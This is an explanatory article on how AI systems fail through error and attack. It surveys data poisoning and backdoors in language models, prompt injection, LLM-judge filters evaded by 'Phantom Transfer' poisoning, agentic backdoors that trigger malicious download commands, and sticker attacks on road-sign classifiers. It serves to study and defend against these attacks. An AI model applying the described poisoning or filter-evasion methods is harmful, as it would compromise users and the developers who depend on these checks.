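# Protecting AI systems against manipulation and error

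## How AI systems come to fail, by accident and by attack

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a trained program that turns an input into a prediction, text or an action. Developers choose a general design with many adjustable numbers rather than writing the model's rules by hand. A training procedure then changes those numbers until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Some models use blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate a patient's risk of dying. A language model learns from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and the same ability lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write code. An AI system includes the model, the data, the surrounding software, the instructions, any tools the model can operate and the people who act on the results. A hospital's AI system can therefore work badly even when its model is good.

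AI systems can fail through error or manipulation. An error is an unintended failure in data, objective, code, configuration or use. Manipulation is a change to data, inputs, components or instructions, usually deliberate, that makes a system behave in ways its operator does not want. The standard reference on manipulation is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It does not cover accidental flaws in design and implementation. A hospital or a welfare office has to deal with both errors and manipulation, and Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers accuracy and cybersecurity together.

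### Six stages, and what can go wrong at each

Building and using an AI system involves collecting data, training a model on it, testing the model, releasing it in a product, keeping it running and using its outputs to make decisions. Vassilev and colleagues divide this process only into training and deployment. That division suits attacks well enough, but many accidents begin during testing or when people use the system. They describe all the attacks covered below.

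| Stage | Accidental failure | Deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Nearly all the X-rays come from one hospital | An attacker puts false examples on web pages that developers collect |
| Training | The model learns a scanner's markings instead of the disease | A company hired to do the training builds in a hidden trigger |
| Testing | The test set holds too few patients from a rare group to reveal a problem | An attacker publishes a model that passes tests at full size and turns harmful once users compress it |
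| Release | A developer ships the product with a wrong setting | An attacker alters a software library on which the product depends |
| Operation | The patients change and the model does not | A person wears printed spectacle frames that make face recognition identify someone else |
| Human use | A programmer accepts insecure code from an AI assistant without checking it | Planted text leads a chatbot to coax private details out of its user |

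Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what the model learns. The attacker needs control of only part of the data, and can add samples or alter existing ones. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Vassilev and colleagues date the first backdoor made by poisoning to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. An attacker who controls the training code can also install a backdoor without changing the data.

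An adversarial example is an input altered, often in ways a person would overlook, to make a model misread it without any change to the model.

Prompt injection is text in an input that a language model follows as if its user or operator had written it. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, so a command in a web page looks much like one from the operator. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters database commands in a field meant for data. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in a page or document that the model will read later, instead of sending it to the model directly, and the person harmed is often the user. The danger is greater with an agent, a language model connected to tools that let it act, because the planted text can trigger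 actions.

One accidental cause of failure is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes a change in how common each outcome is from a change in what a given outcome looks like. A clinic that sees fewer sick people than the training hospital has the first problem, and a clinic with a new scanner may have the second. Using a model can also cause the shift. Eskenazi, in *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, reports that researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine and the University of Michigan found that using predictions to adjust care can undo the assumptions behind the model, often for the worse. For example, when doctors act on a warning and save the patient, the patient's record shows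 the warning signs followed by a recovery.

Misconfiguration is a wrong setting in a system whose parts otherwise work as designed. Examples include an alarm threshold copied from another hospital and an account with far more access than its task requires. NIST's glossary of attacks has no entry for misconfiguration.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can touch

A threat model is an explicit account of those three things. Without one, calling a system secure has no definite meaning, because a defence that stops an outsider may do nothing against a supplier who handles the training data.

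Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into four kinds. An attacker may try to make the system unusable, make it produce wrong outputs of the attacker's choosing, or extract private information from it. If the system generates text or images, an attacker may also try to get around the owner's restrictions on harmful use.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Many real cases fall in between. Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, and an attacker can also build a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and then use that attack on the real target.

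An attacker may have access to the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs, or outside documents that the system reads. This access determines which attacks are possible. For example, a backdoor attack through poisoned data requires access to the training data, to teach the model to respond to a trigger, and later to an input, to insert that trigger.

The real-world attacks that Vassilev and colleagues collect look cruder than those that laboratory research tends to assume. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, with methods including masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring rather than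 by mathematical optimisation. This sample is biased because it excludes any page made well enough to pass the detector with high confidence. Even so, the evidence suggests that a threat model needs to cover crude attackers as well as expert ones.

### Why an average test score hides both kinds of failure

Before release, developers usually test a model on examples it was not trained on and report a single figure, such as the share of correct answers. Because this figure is an average over the test set, it can be high even if the model fails seriously on a small share of the test examples or on inputs the set does not cover.

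Testing usually misses a backdoor because only the attacker knows the trigger. The test set will almost never contain it, and the model can perform as well as a clean one on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues explain that poisoning meant to ruin a model's overall performance is easier to notice because it lowers the standard performance measures. Average test performance also misses adversarial examples, because a test set samples inputs as they normally occur, while an attacker searches for the ones the model handles worst.

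Accidental failures tend to be concentrated in a small share of cases, so a model can fail often on those cases and still have a high overall score. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 scans, 900 from one hospital and 100 from another. If it reads 95% of the first group correctly and 60% of the second, its overall accuracy is 91.5%, even though it misreads 40% of the scans from the second hospital.

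Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients that nobody had labelled. Poor performance was concentrated where cases were rare, badly labelled or subtle, or where the model relied on a misleading cue. Testing each relevant group, scanner type and patient category separately, as *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises, can reveal these differences, but testers have to know which groups to look for. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) starts from the problem that the records needed to define those groups may be incomplete or missing. Measuring fairness between groups is difficult for the same reason.

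Moving a model to a new setting makes failures more likely. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi explains that the model with the best average score can be the worst one for 6 to 75% of the data in a new setting. A hospital can't predict much about its own patients from such a wide range, so it needs external validation, which means testing the model on people or places that weren't used to develop it, with independent evaluators where possible.

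### Rare cases and false alarms

Averages also mislead when a system looks for something rare. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and it matters most to a person who has been flagged.

Take 10,000 cases, of which 2% are real, and a system with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. There are 200 real cases; the system flags 180 and misses 20. Of the 9,800 other cases it wrongly flags 10%, which makes 980. Someone now has 1,160 flagged cases to deal with, and only 180 are real:

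Precision = 180 / (180 + 980) ≈ 15.5%

Although the system is right 90% of the time, more than five in six of its flags are false. A system that flagged nobody would be right 98% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here. Raising sensitivity until the system caught all 200 real cases would increase precision only to about 17%. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false flags to 98 and increase precision to about 65%, because nearly all the mistakes come from the 9,800 ordinary cases.

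Precision also depends on how common real cases are where the system runs. If 20% of cases are real, the original system flags 1,800 real cases and 800 false ones, so its precision is about 69%. A developer could honestly measure that figure on a test set, then sell the system to an office where only 2% of cases are real and its precision is 15.5%. This is the simplest kind of distribution shift, and it can lower precision even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

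Whether 15.5% is tolerable depends on what follows a flag. A nurse can check a chart and move on, but a family whose benefits stop may not learn that a computer flagged them, and so be unable to contest it. Missed cases also do harm, and can be far more common than in this example. Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), a press account of the university's research, reports that models that predict death in hospital failed to recognise 66% of injuries, a sensitivity of 34%.

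The same arithmetic limits defences against attack. If a filter with 90% sensitivity and specificity scans a million messages, 100 of which carry injected instructions, it catches 90 of those 100 and raises 99,990 false alarms, more than any security team will read.

### Preventing, detecting, containing and reversing

Prevention stops a failure from happening, detection alerts someone to it, containment limits the damage while the failure lasts, and reversal restores the earlier state. A team may be good at one of these and bad at another, so it helps to distinguish them.

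Developers can try to prevent a model from being poisoned by screening its training data and restricting who may change them. They can try to detect a backdoor by inspecting the finished model, though Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers designed most such methods for image classifiers with fixed triggers. Containment means planning for the model to misbehave. The main tool is least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access that the task needs. For example, a model that cannot send email cannot leak files by email, whatever it has learned. Reversal depends on change control, the rules on who may alter a running system, who reviews the change and how to undo it. Restoring an older version of ordinary software is routine, but removing what a model has learned from bad data is harder. The exact method is to retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier saved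 copy. Neither restoring software nor retraining a model undoes harm already done, such as an arrest or a missed diagnosis.

No single defence is reliable enough to stand alone. Many published defences have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to defeat. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 existing defences. Engineers therefore layer defences, a practice known as defence in depth. They do this partly because different defences cover different problems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent needs limits on its actions even when its information is sound, and that those limits cannot fully neutralise poisoned information coming in.

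If layers of protection fail independently, the chance that an attack passes all of them is the product of their separate miss rates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. Dung and Mai (2025) give the two extremes in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time and do so independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail on the same occasions, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single layer.

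Real systems fall between these extremes, and even a small shared weakness can greatly reduce the protection that layers provide together. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are fully independent, 0.1% of attacks get through all three. Now suppose that 2% of attacks exploit a flaw common to all three layers, and that their misses on the remaining attacks are independent. Each layer still misses 10% when tested alone, but together they let through slightly more than 2%, about twenty times as many as before. Adding more layers with the same flaw cannot bring the figure below 2%. An attacker who finds the flaw will use it every time, so 2% will no longer be a good estimate of how many attacks get through.

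AI defences are likely to share flaws. A common safeguard for a language model is a second language model that checks its inputs or outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors may fail on the same cases as the models they monitor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding, across many pairs of models, that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. Human reviewers can also repeat a machine's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first is therefore no longer an independent layer of defence.

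For this reason, Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a safety technique that fails in different circumstances from the others over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances. Their analysis is theoretical and concerns safety methods for highly capable AI, but the same arithmetic applies to a hospital or a bank. If a first filter misses 10% of attacks and a second misses exactly the same ones, the two together still miss 10%. If the second filter instead misses half of all attacks, but independently of the first, together they miss only 5%.

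## False and malicious text planted in training data

Developers train a large language model (LLM) in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text using billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), many of them from the public web. In post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen collections to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Because anyone can publish on the web and a pretraining corpus is too large to read in full, an attacker may be able to get text into a company's training data without access to its computers.

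Earlier research on this kind of data poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models seemed fairly safe because developers train them on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more of it. For a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

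### How many documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model whatever the size of its training corpus. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model size and data. The team planted 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents in the data for each combination and repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

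The planted documents taught a backdoor that does little harm in itself: after a trigger phrase the model should write gibberish. Each document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. Gibberish has the practical advantage that researchers can measure it during pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions. They measured it with perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is:

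Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as a choice between 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

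With 250 or 500 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the dilution.

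The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage for other behaviours. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the same switch through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a finished model further on their own examples. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning, because a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on every benchmark.

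These results have limits. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and the experiment doesn't show how many documents a more complicated one would need. Thirteen billion parameters is small for a commercial model. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the Pythia backdoor, and a short round of training on German questions with English answers cut it almost to zero. That short round targeted the planted behaviour, though, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't target it as precisely. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training. They also put their documents directly into the corpus, which a real attacker can't do.

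### Whether planted text reaches the corpus

A model can learn from a planted comment only if a crawler saves the page, extraction software keeps the comment, and the developer's filters let the page through. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds of this happening to comments planted on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several open training corpora.

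Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment system. Extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Simple rules on matters such as length and repetition then passed 28.8% of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters passed about 5.5%. The estimate is the product:

P(inclusion) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

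An attacker who wants 250 planted comments in the corpus would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Software that posts comments automatically can manage that.

The figure could be too high or too low. It includes every page where the attacker finds no comment system, so someone who already had a list of pages with comments would need only about 6,300 successful posts. But many comment systems require an account: in a separate breakdown of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% had forms open to people without one. If the attacker can use only those, the number of pages to try rises to about 820,000. Spam filters and moderators, which the simulation leaves out, would raise it further.

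A bigger problem is that 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 documents. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. To plant the same number of tokens, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and more than six million attempts. Neither experiment varied document length, so it is unclear whether an attack's success depends on the number of documents or the number of tokens. The inclusion estimate shows that comments can get into a corpus, but not that 190,000 attempts would produce a working backdoor.

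Advertisements did not provide a similar way to plant text in training data, even though anyone can buy space on other people's pages. Common Crawl saves a page before running the scripts that fetch its advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame whose text the page itself does not contain. The few slots with readable text held automatic suggestions or stray code, and nothing an advertiser had written.

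### Real propaganda, and the difference between training and search

The best-known suspected real-world attempt to plant false text in training data is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that they are meant for crawlers and chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found a much lower rate, with about 5% of the answers collected from four chatbots repeating such claims. It attributed the problem mainly to questions on which few reliable sources exist.

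Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a false claim in an answer may not have come from training. A page found by search can affect answers within hours, until the chatbot's operator blocks the site. Text learned in training affects only models trained after the text appeared, but it can affect their answers even when search is off and the original page is gone. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to ask the same model the same questions with and without search, and ideally look for the claims in its training data. Neither study examined the chatbots' training data, so the Pravda network is much stronger evidence that false text reaches chatbots than that anyone has poisoned a model's training.

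### Whether the effect survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the case that the gibberish experiment left open. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. The planted text linked a trigger to a command that would download and run a program under the attacker's control. They then trained every model to act as an agent that types commands on a user's computer, using three stages of post-training without poison: example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and automatically marked practice on command-line tasks.

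The team compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which can appear in the user's own request without the attacker doing anything further. They also compared two styles of planted text, imitation conversations and ordinary documents that state the link as a fact. The documents worked much better. The table gives their results after all post-training, averaged over three seeds.

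| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary path, at least once in 32 attempts | Ordinary path, per attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues lead with an attack success rate of about 93%, which is the share of prompts on which the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, it did so about half the time. The higher figure is also useful because an agent with many users gives the attacker many attempts. Results varied widely between runs. The 51.9% average for the 1.7-billion-parameter model comes from runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they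 did as well on ordinary tasks as unpoisoned agents.

The attack was much weaker with less poison. The researchers tested lower poison rates on the largest model with the rare string, using a single seed. Success over 32 attempts was 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably due to chance. With 250 documents, success was 0% in every run.

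These results can be compared with the gibberish experiment by counting tokens. A rate of 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed. The lowest rate on the largest model, 0.0005%, is about 500,000 tokens, close to their amount. With roughly the same quantity of poison, the gibberish experiment produced reliable gibberish before any post-training, while the other experiment produced a specific harmful command in 0.07% of single attempts after post-training. The failure with 250 documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because these documents were short and totalled only about 50,000 tokens. Still, the finding that a small fixed number of documents is enough has support only for simple behaviours, and mostly in models that have not gone through post-training.

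The table suggests that larger models are more vulnerable, which seems to conflict with another result from Graf and colleagues. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on planted questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to answers on the attacker's side. For the largest model, poison at 0.1% raised that rate from 52.5% to 71.5%, a gain of 19 points. After clean instruction tuning (post-training on examples of instructions and good answers), 2.6 points of that gain remained, or about 14%. The smallest model kept about 40% of its gain.

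The two experiments may conflict largely because they measured different things. A preference between two companies affects ordinary answers, which instruction tuning reshapes. A trigger almost never appears in clean post-training data, so that data does little to correct the response to it. The style of the planted text may matter too. The comments were short questions and answers, closer to the imitation conversations of Hu and colleagues, which also mostly failed. On the largest model, those conversations reached 3.2% over 32 attempts with the ordinary path and 0.0% with the rare string.

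The increase with model size is also less certain than it appears in the table. In single runs with 50,000 planted documents and a corpus matched to each model, the success rate with the rare string was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. No experiment has tested a preference and a triggered command on the same models with the same post-training. For now, developers can't rely on either size or post-training to remove poison, and the evidence is too limited to predict how a much larger commercial model would respond.

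### False medical claims

A false medical claim can do harm without a trigger, because patients and doctors will ask about the subject anyway. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation, which would be a million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. The models were more likely to produce harmful medical statements, yet they scored as well as clean models on the standard medical benchmarks.

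A hospital that chose between models by their exam scores would therefore have had no reason to reject a poisoned one. Exam scores are a weak guide even without poisoning. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on more than 2,400 real patient cases, in which clinicians reached 88 to 93% diagnostic accuracy and the best model scored 16 to 25 points lower. It also describes a study of 100 emergency visits in which 42% of the discharge summaries written by GPT-4 contained invented material. When models make errors this often without being poisoned, a doctor who spots a false statement has little reason to suspect an attack, and a patient is even less likely to recognise one.

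Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead of its training data. Their check compares each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relations between medical concepts:

1. Software picks out the medical terms in an answer, such as the names of drugs and diseases.
2. It arranges them into triplets, each made of two terms and the relation between them, for example "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes".
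3. It searches the graph for the closest match to each triplet.
4. If a triplet has no match, the software flags the passage as possibly harmful.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, which is its sensitivity. The researchers also report an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Precision works out to about 80%, so roughly one in five flagged passages was a false alarm. That share would be higher in everyday use if harmful passages are rarer there than in the test.

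Because the check examines only the answer, it works the same whether a false claim came from an attacker, an honest mistake on a web page, or the model making it up. It also depends entirely on the graph, so it will wrongly flag a sound new treatment that the graph lacks. Advice that leaves out an essential warning may contain no false relation, in which case the check would pass it. A hospital could use the check to decide which answers a clinician must read first, but it couldn't assume that unflagged answers are safe, because the check misses 8.1% of harmful content.

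### Filtering, rewriting and provenance

Ordinary quality filters already block most planted comments, although they judge the page as a whole and cannot recognise an attack. In the comment simulation, they passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with the original ones, so an attacker would have to try about 18 times as many pages. A dedicated poison filter would also increase the number of attempts needed. If 250 documents are enough for an attack and the filter catches 90%, the attacker can submit 2,500. Deduplication, which removes repeated text, made no difference in the simulation, and an attacker can in any case use a language model to vary the text.

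Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in a cleaner style before training. Graf and colleagues tested how often poisoned text survives this. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger for harmful answers in 6.7%, so rewriting is a promising defence against the crude backdoors used in most experiments. But false claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text even when that meaning is false. Rewriting might even make medical misinformation from a bad source read as if it came from a good one.

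*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents the hardest test of filtering so far, an attack that hides a preference in fine-tuning text that never mentions its subject. One model is told to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer thousands of everyday questions briefly. Filters then delete every answer with a detectable reference to the target. A second model trained on the remaining, harmless-looking answers becomes far more likely to name the target when asked about its favourites, even if the two models come from different companies.

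The attack survived 10 data-level defences and a control that deleted a random tenth of the data. A language model judge told the method and the target flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples, about the rate at which the filters wrongly flagged clean ones, although the same kind of judge had caught every poisoned sample in several older attacks. With Ronald Reagan as the target, GPT-4.1 named him in 80% of answers after the control, 64% after the judge's filtering and 60% after another model had paraphrased every sample. Paraphrasing had a larger effect in some other cases, cutting the figure for GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%.

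This result is much better evidence of what filters can detect than of what a stranger on the web can do. In the main experiments, every sample in the dataset was poisoned. Success depended on the percentage of poisoned samples, not the count. For example, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A few hundred comments in a huge corpus could not reach such a percentage, but a contractor who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could. The contrast with the gibberish experiment shows that whether count or percentage matters depends on the attack.

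If inspecting the text can fail this badly, developers need to know where it came from. For each document, provenance records list the source, the date the developer collected it and who could edit it. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find late additions. None of these steps requires anyone to recognise the poison. A developer who later discovers a bad source can also use the records to find everything that came from it before retraining. However, the suggested rules discard a lot of honest writing, and respected sources can also contain planted text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. The proposals are sensible, but Graf and colleagues did not test how much poison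 they would stop.

### Checking and containing the finished model

Audits of the trained model are another layer of defence, and they fail in different circumstances from filters. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models simple questions about what they liked. A second model, acting as judge, found something wrong in 100% of the evaluations, but it also raised false alarms in 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over several steps, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. When the researchers made the preference appear only after a trigger, direct questions also worked much less well. An audit can find a change in a model's general behaviour, but it is unlikely to find one that depends on a trigger the auditor doesn't think of.

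The most dependable protection for an agent may be to limit what it can do, because it has to issue a command before it can do damage, whatever trigger an attacker has planted. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend running agents in an isolated environment with least privilege, allowing only approved commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. The same limits would help against tampered code packages and malicious instructions that an agent reads during use. They don't protect someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine and receives a planted falsehood, because the answer itself is harmful.

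## Altered road signs that mislead vehicle cameras

An attacker doesn't need access to a car's software or training data to mislead its camera, because road signs stand in public. In a car's sign recognition, a detector finds a sign in the picture and a classifier decides which sign it is. An attacker can try to hide a real sign, make a false one appear, or have one sign mistaken for another. Much of the disagreement over how serious the threat is comes from experiments that tested only one of these.

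### The stop sign experiment

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers to make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They built two classifiers and had white-box access to both. The first, trained on 17 common American signs, was 91% accurate on its test set. The second, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, was 95.7% accurate.

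The stickers took four steps to make:

1. The team photographed stop signs from different distances and angles and in different light, and added artificially cropped, brightened and distorted versions.
2. Software searched for one change to the face of the sign that would push the classifier towards the wrong answer across all these pictures. It favoured changes in few places, which revealed where the classifier was most sensitive.
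3. The software repeated the search with the change confined to those places, in shapes resembling graffiti, and avoided colours that a printer reproduces badly.
4. The team printed the result, cut it out and stuck it on a real stop sign.

The researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They also filmed it from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The American classifier read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs and 84.8% of the frames. The other read it as "Speed Limit 80" in 12 of the 15 photographs and 87.5% of the frames. Both classifiers had recognised nearly every clean stop sign, so the stickers caused the errors.

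The researchers cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it, rather than using a detector to find the sign. When they cropped less carefully, the attack's success rate fell to about 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other. In a 2017 reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, other researchers argued that the attack did not work on the detectors of the day. Eykholt and several colleagues then adapted the method to attack a detector.

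### Why a small change can be enough

A simple classifier could take just two pixels as input, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and output "stop" if their total is above 1 and "speed limit" otherwise. On a graph with one pixel on each axis, every picture is a point, and the diagonal line where the total equals 1 is the decision boundary. A picture at (0.55, 0.52) has a total of 1.07, just on the "stop" side. Darkening both pixels by 0.04 moves it to (0.51, 0.48), where the total is 0.99 and the output is "speed limit". Darkening one pixel by 0.04 and brightening the other by 0.04 leaves the total at 1.07, so the direction of a change matters as well as its size.

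Real images have many thousands of pixel values, which gives a coordinated change much more power. Suppose the classifier adds up 10,000 values and each one moves by 0.01. If the moves are random, most of them cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 1. If they all go the same way, it shifts by 100. For a classifier that multiplies each value by a weight wᵢ before adding, the largest shift possible when no value moves by more than ε is:

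Largest shift = ε × Σ |wᵢ|

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, but near any one image a straight line often approximates it well enough for an attacker. The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's output, and changes the pixels accordingly. Stickers use the same idea but make large changes to the few areas that affect the output most.

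### Tests on cars that people can buy

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, using altered speed limit signs. Success against one system is weak evidence that such attacks work on others. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years.

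The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs, including a later version of the stop sign stickers. They designed a version of each attack on each of two publicly available detectors, which gave six versions. They had no access to the cars' software, so the attacks had to carry over from the detectors to the cars. One of the four cars recognised both stop signs and 25 mph signs, and the other three recognised one type each. The researchers tested all six versions on these five pairs of car and sign, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

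Two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.67%. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The average success rate in the original papers was 51.6% for attacks transferred from one laboratory model to another. The reported rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would work on the cars. The attack with a reported rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while the stickers, with a reported rate of 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

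Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success. Earlier papers mostly averaged success over single video frames. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it was needed. To test whether the cars kept signs in memory, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

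This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has five chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack has a 50% chance of working each time. To hide a sign, the attack has to work all five times:

P(sign hidden) = 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

A false sign has to fool the camera only once:

P(false sign accepted) = 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to measurements on laboratory detectors. Stickers designed with full knowledge of the detector hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but the estimated chance of hiding it throughout a vehicle's approach was 6.6%. For another method, tested on models other than the one it was designed for, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one.

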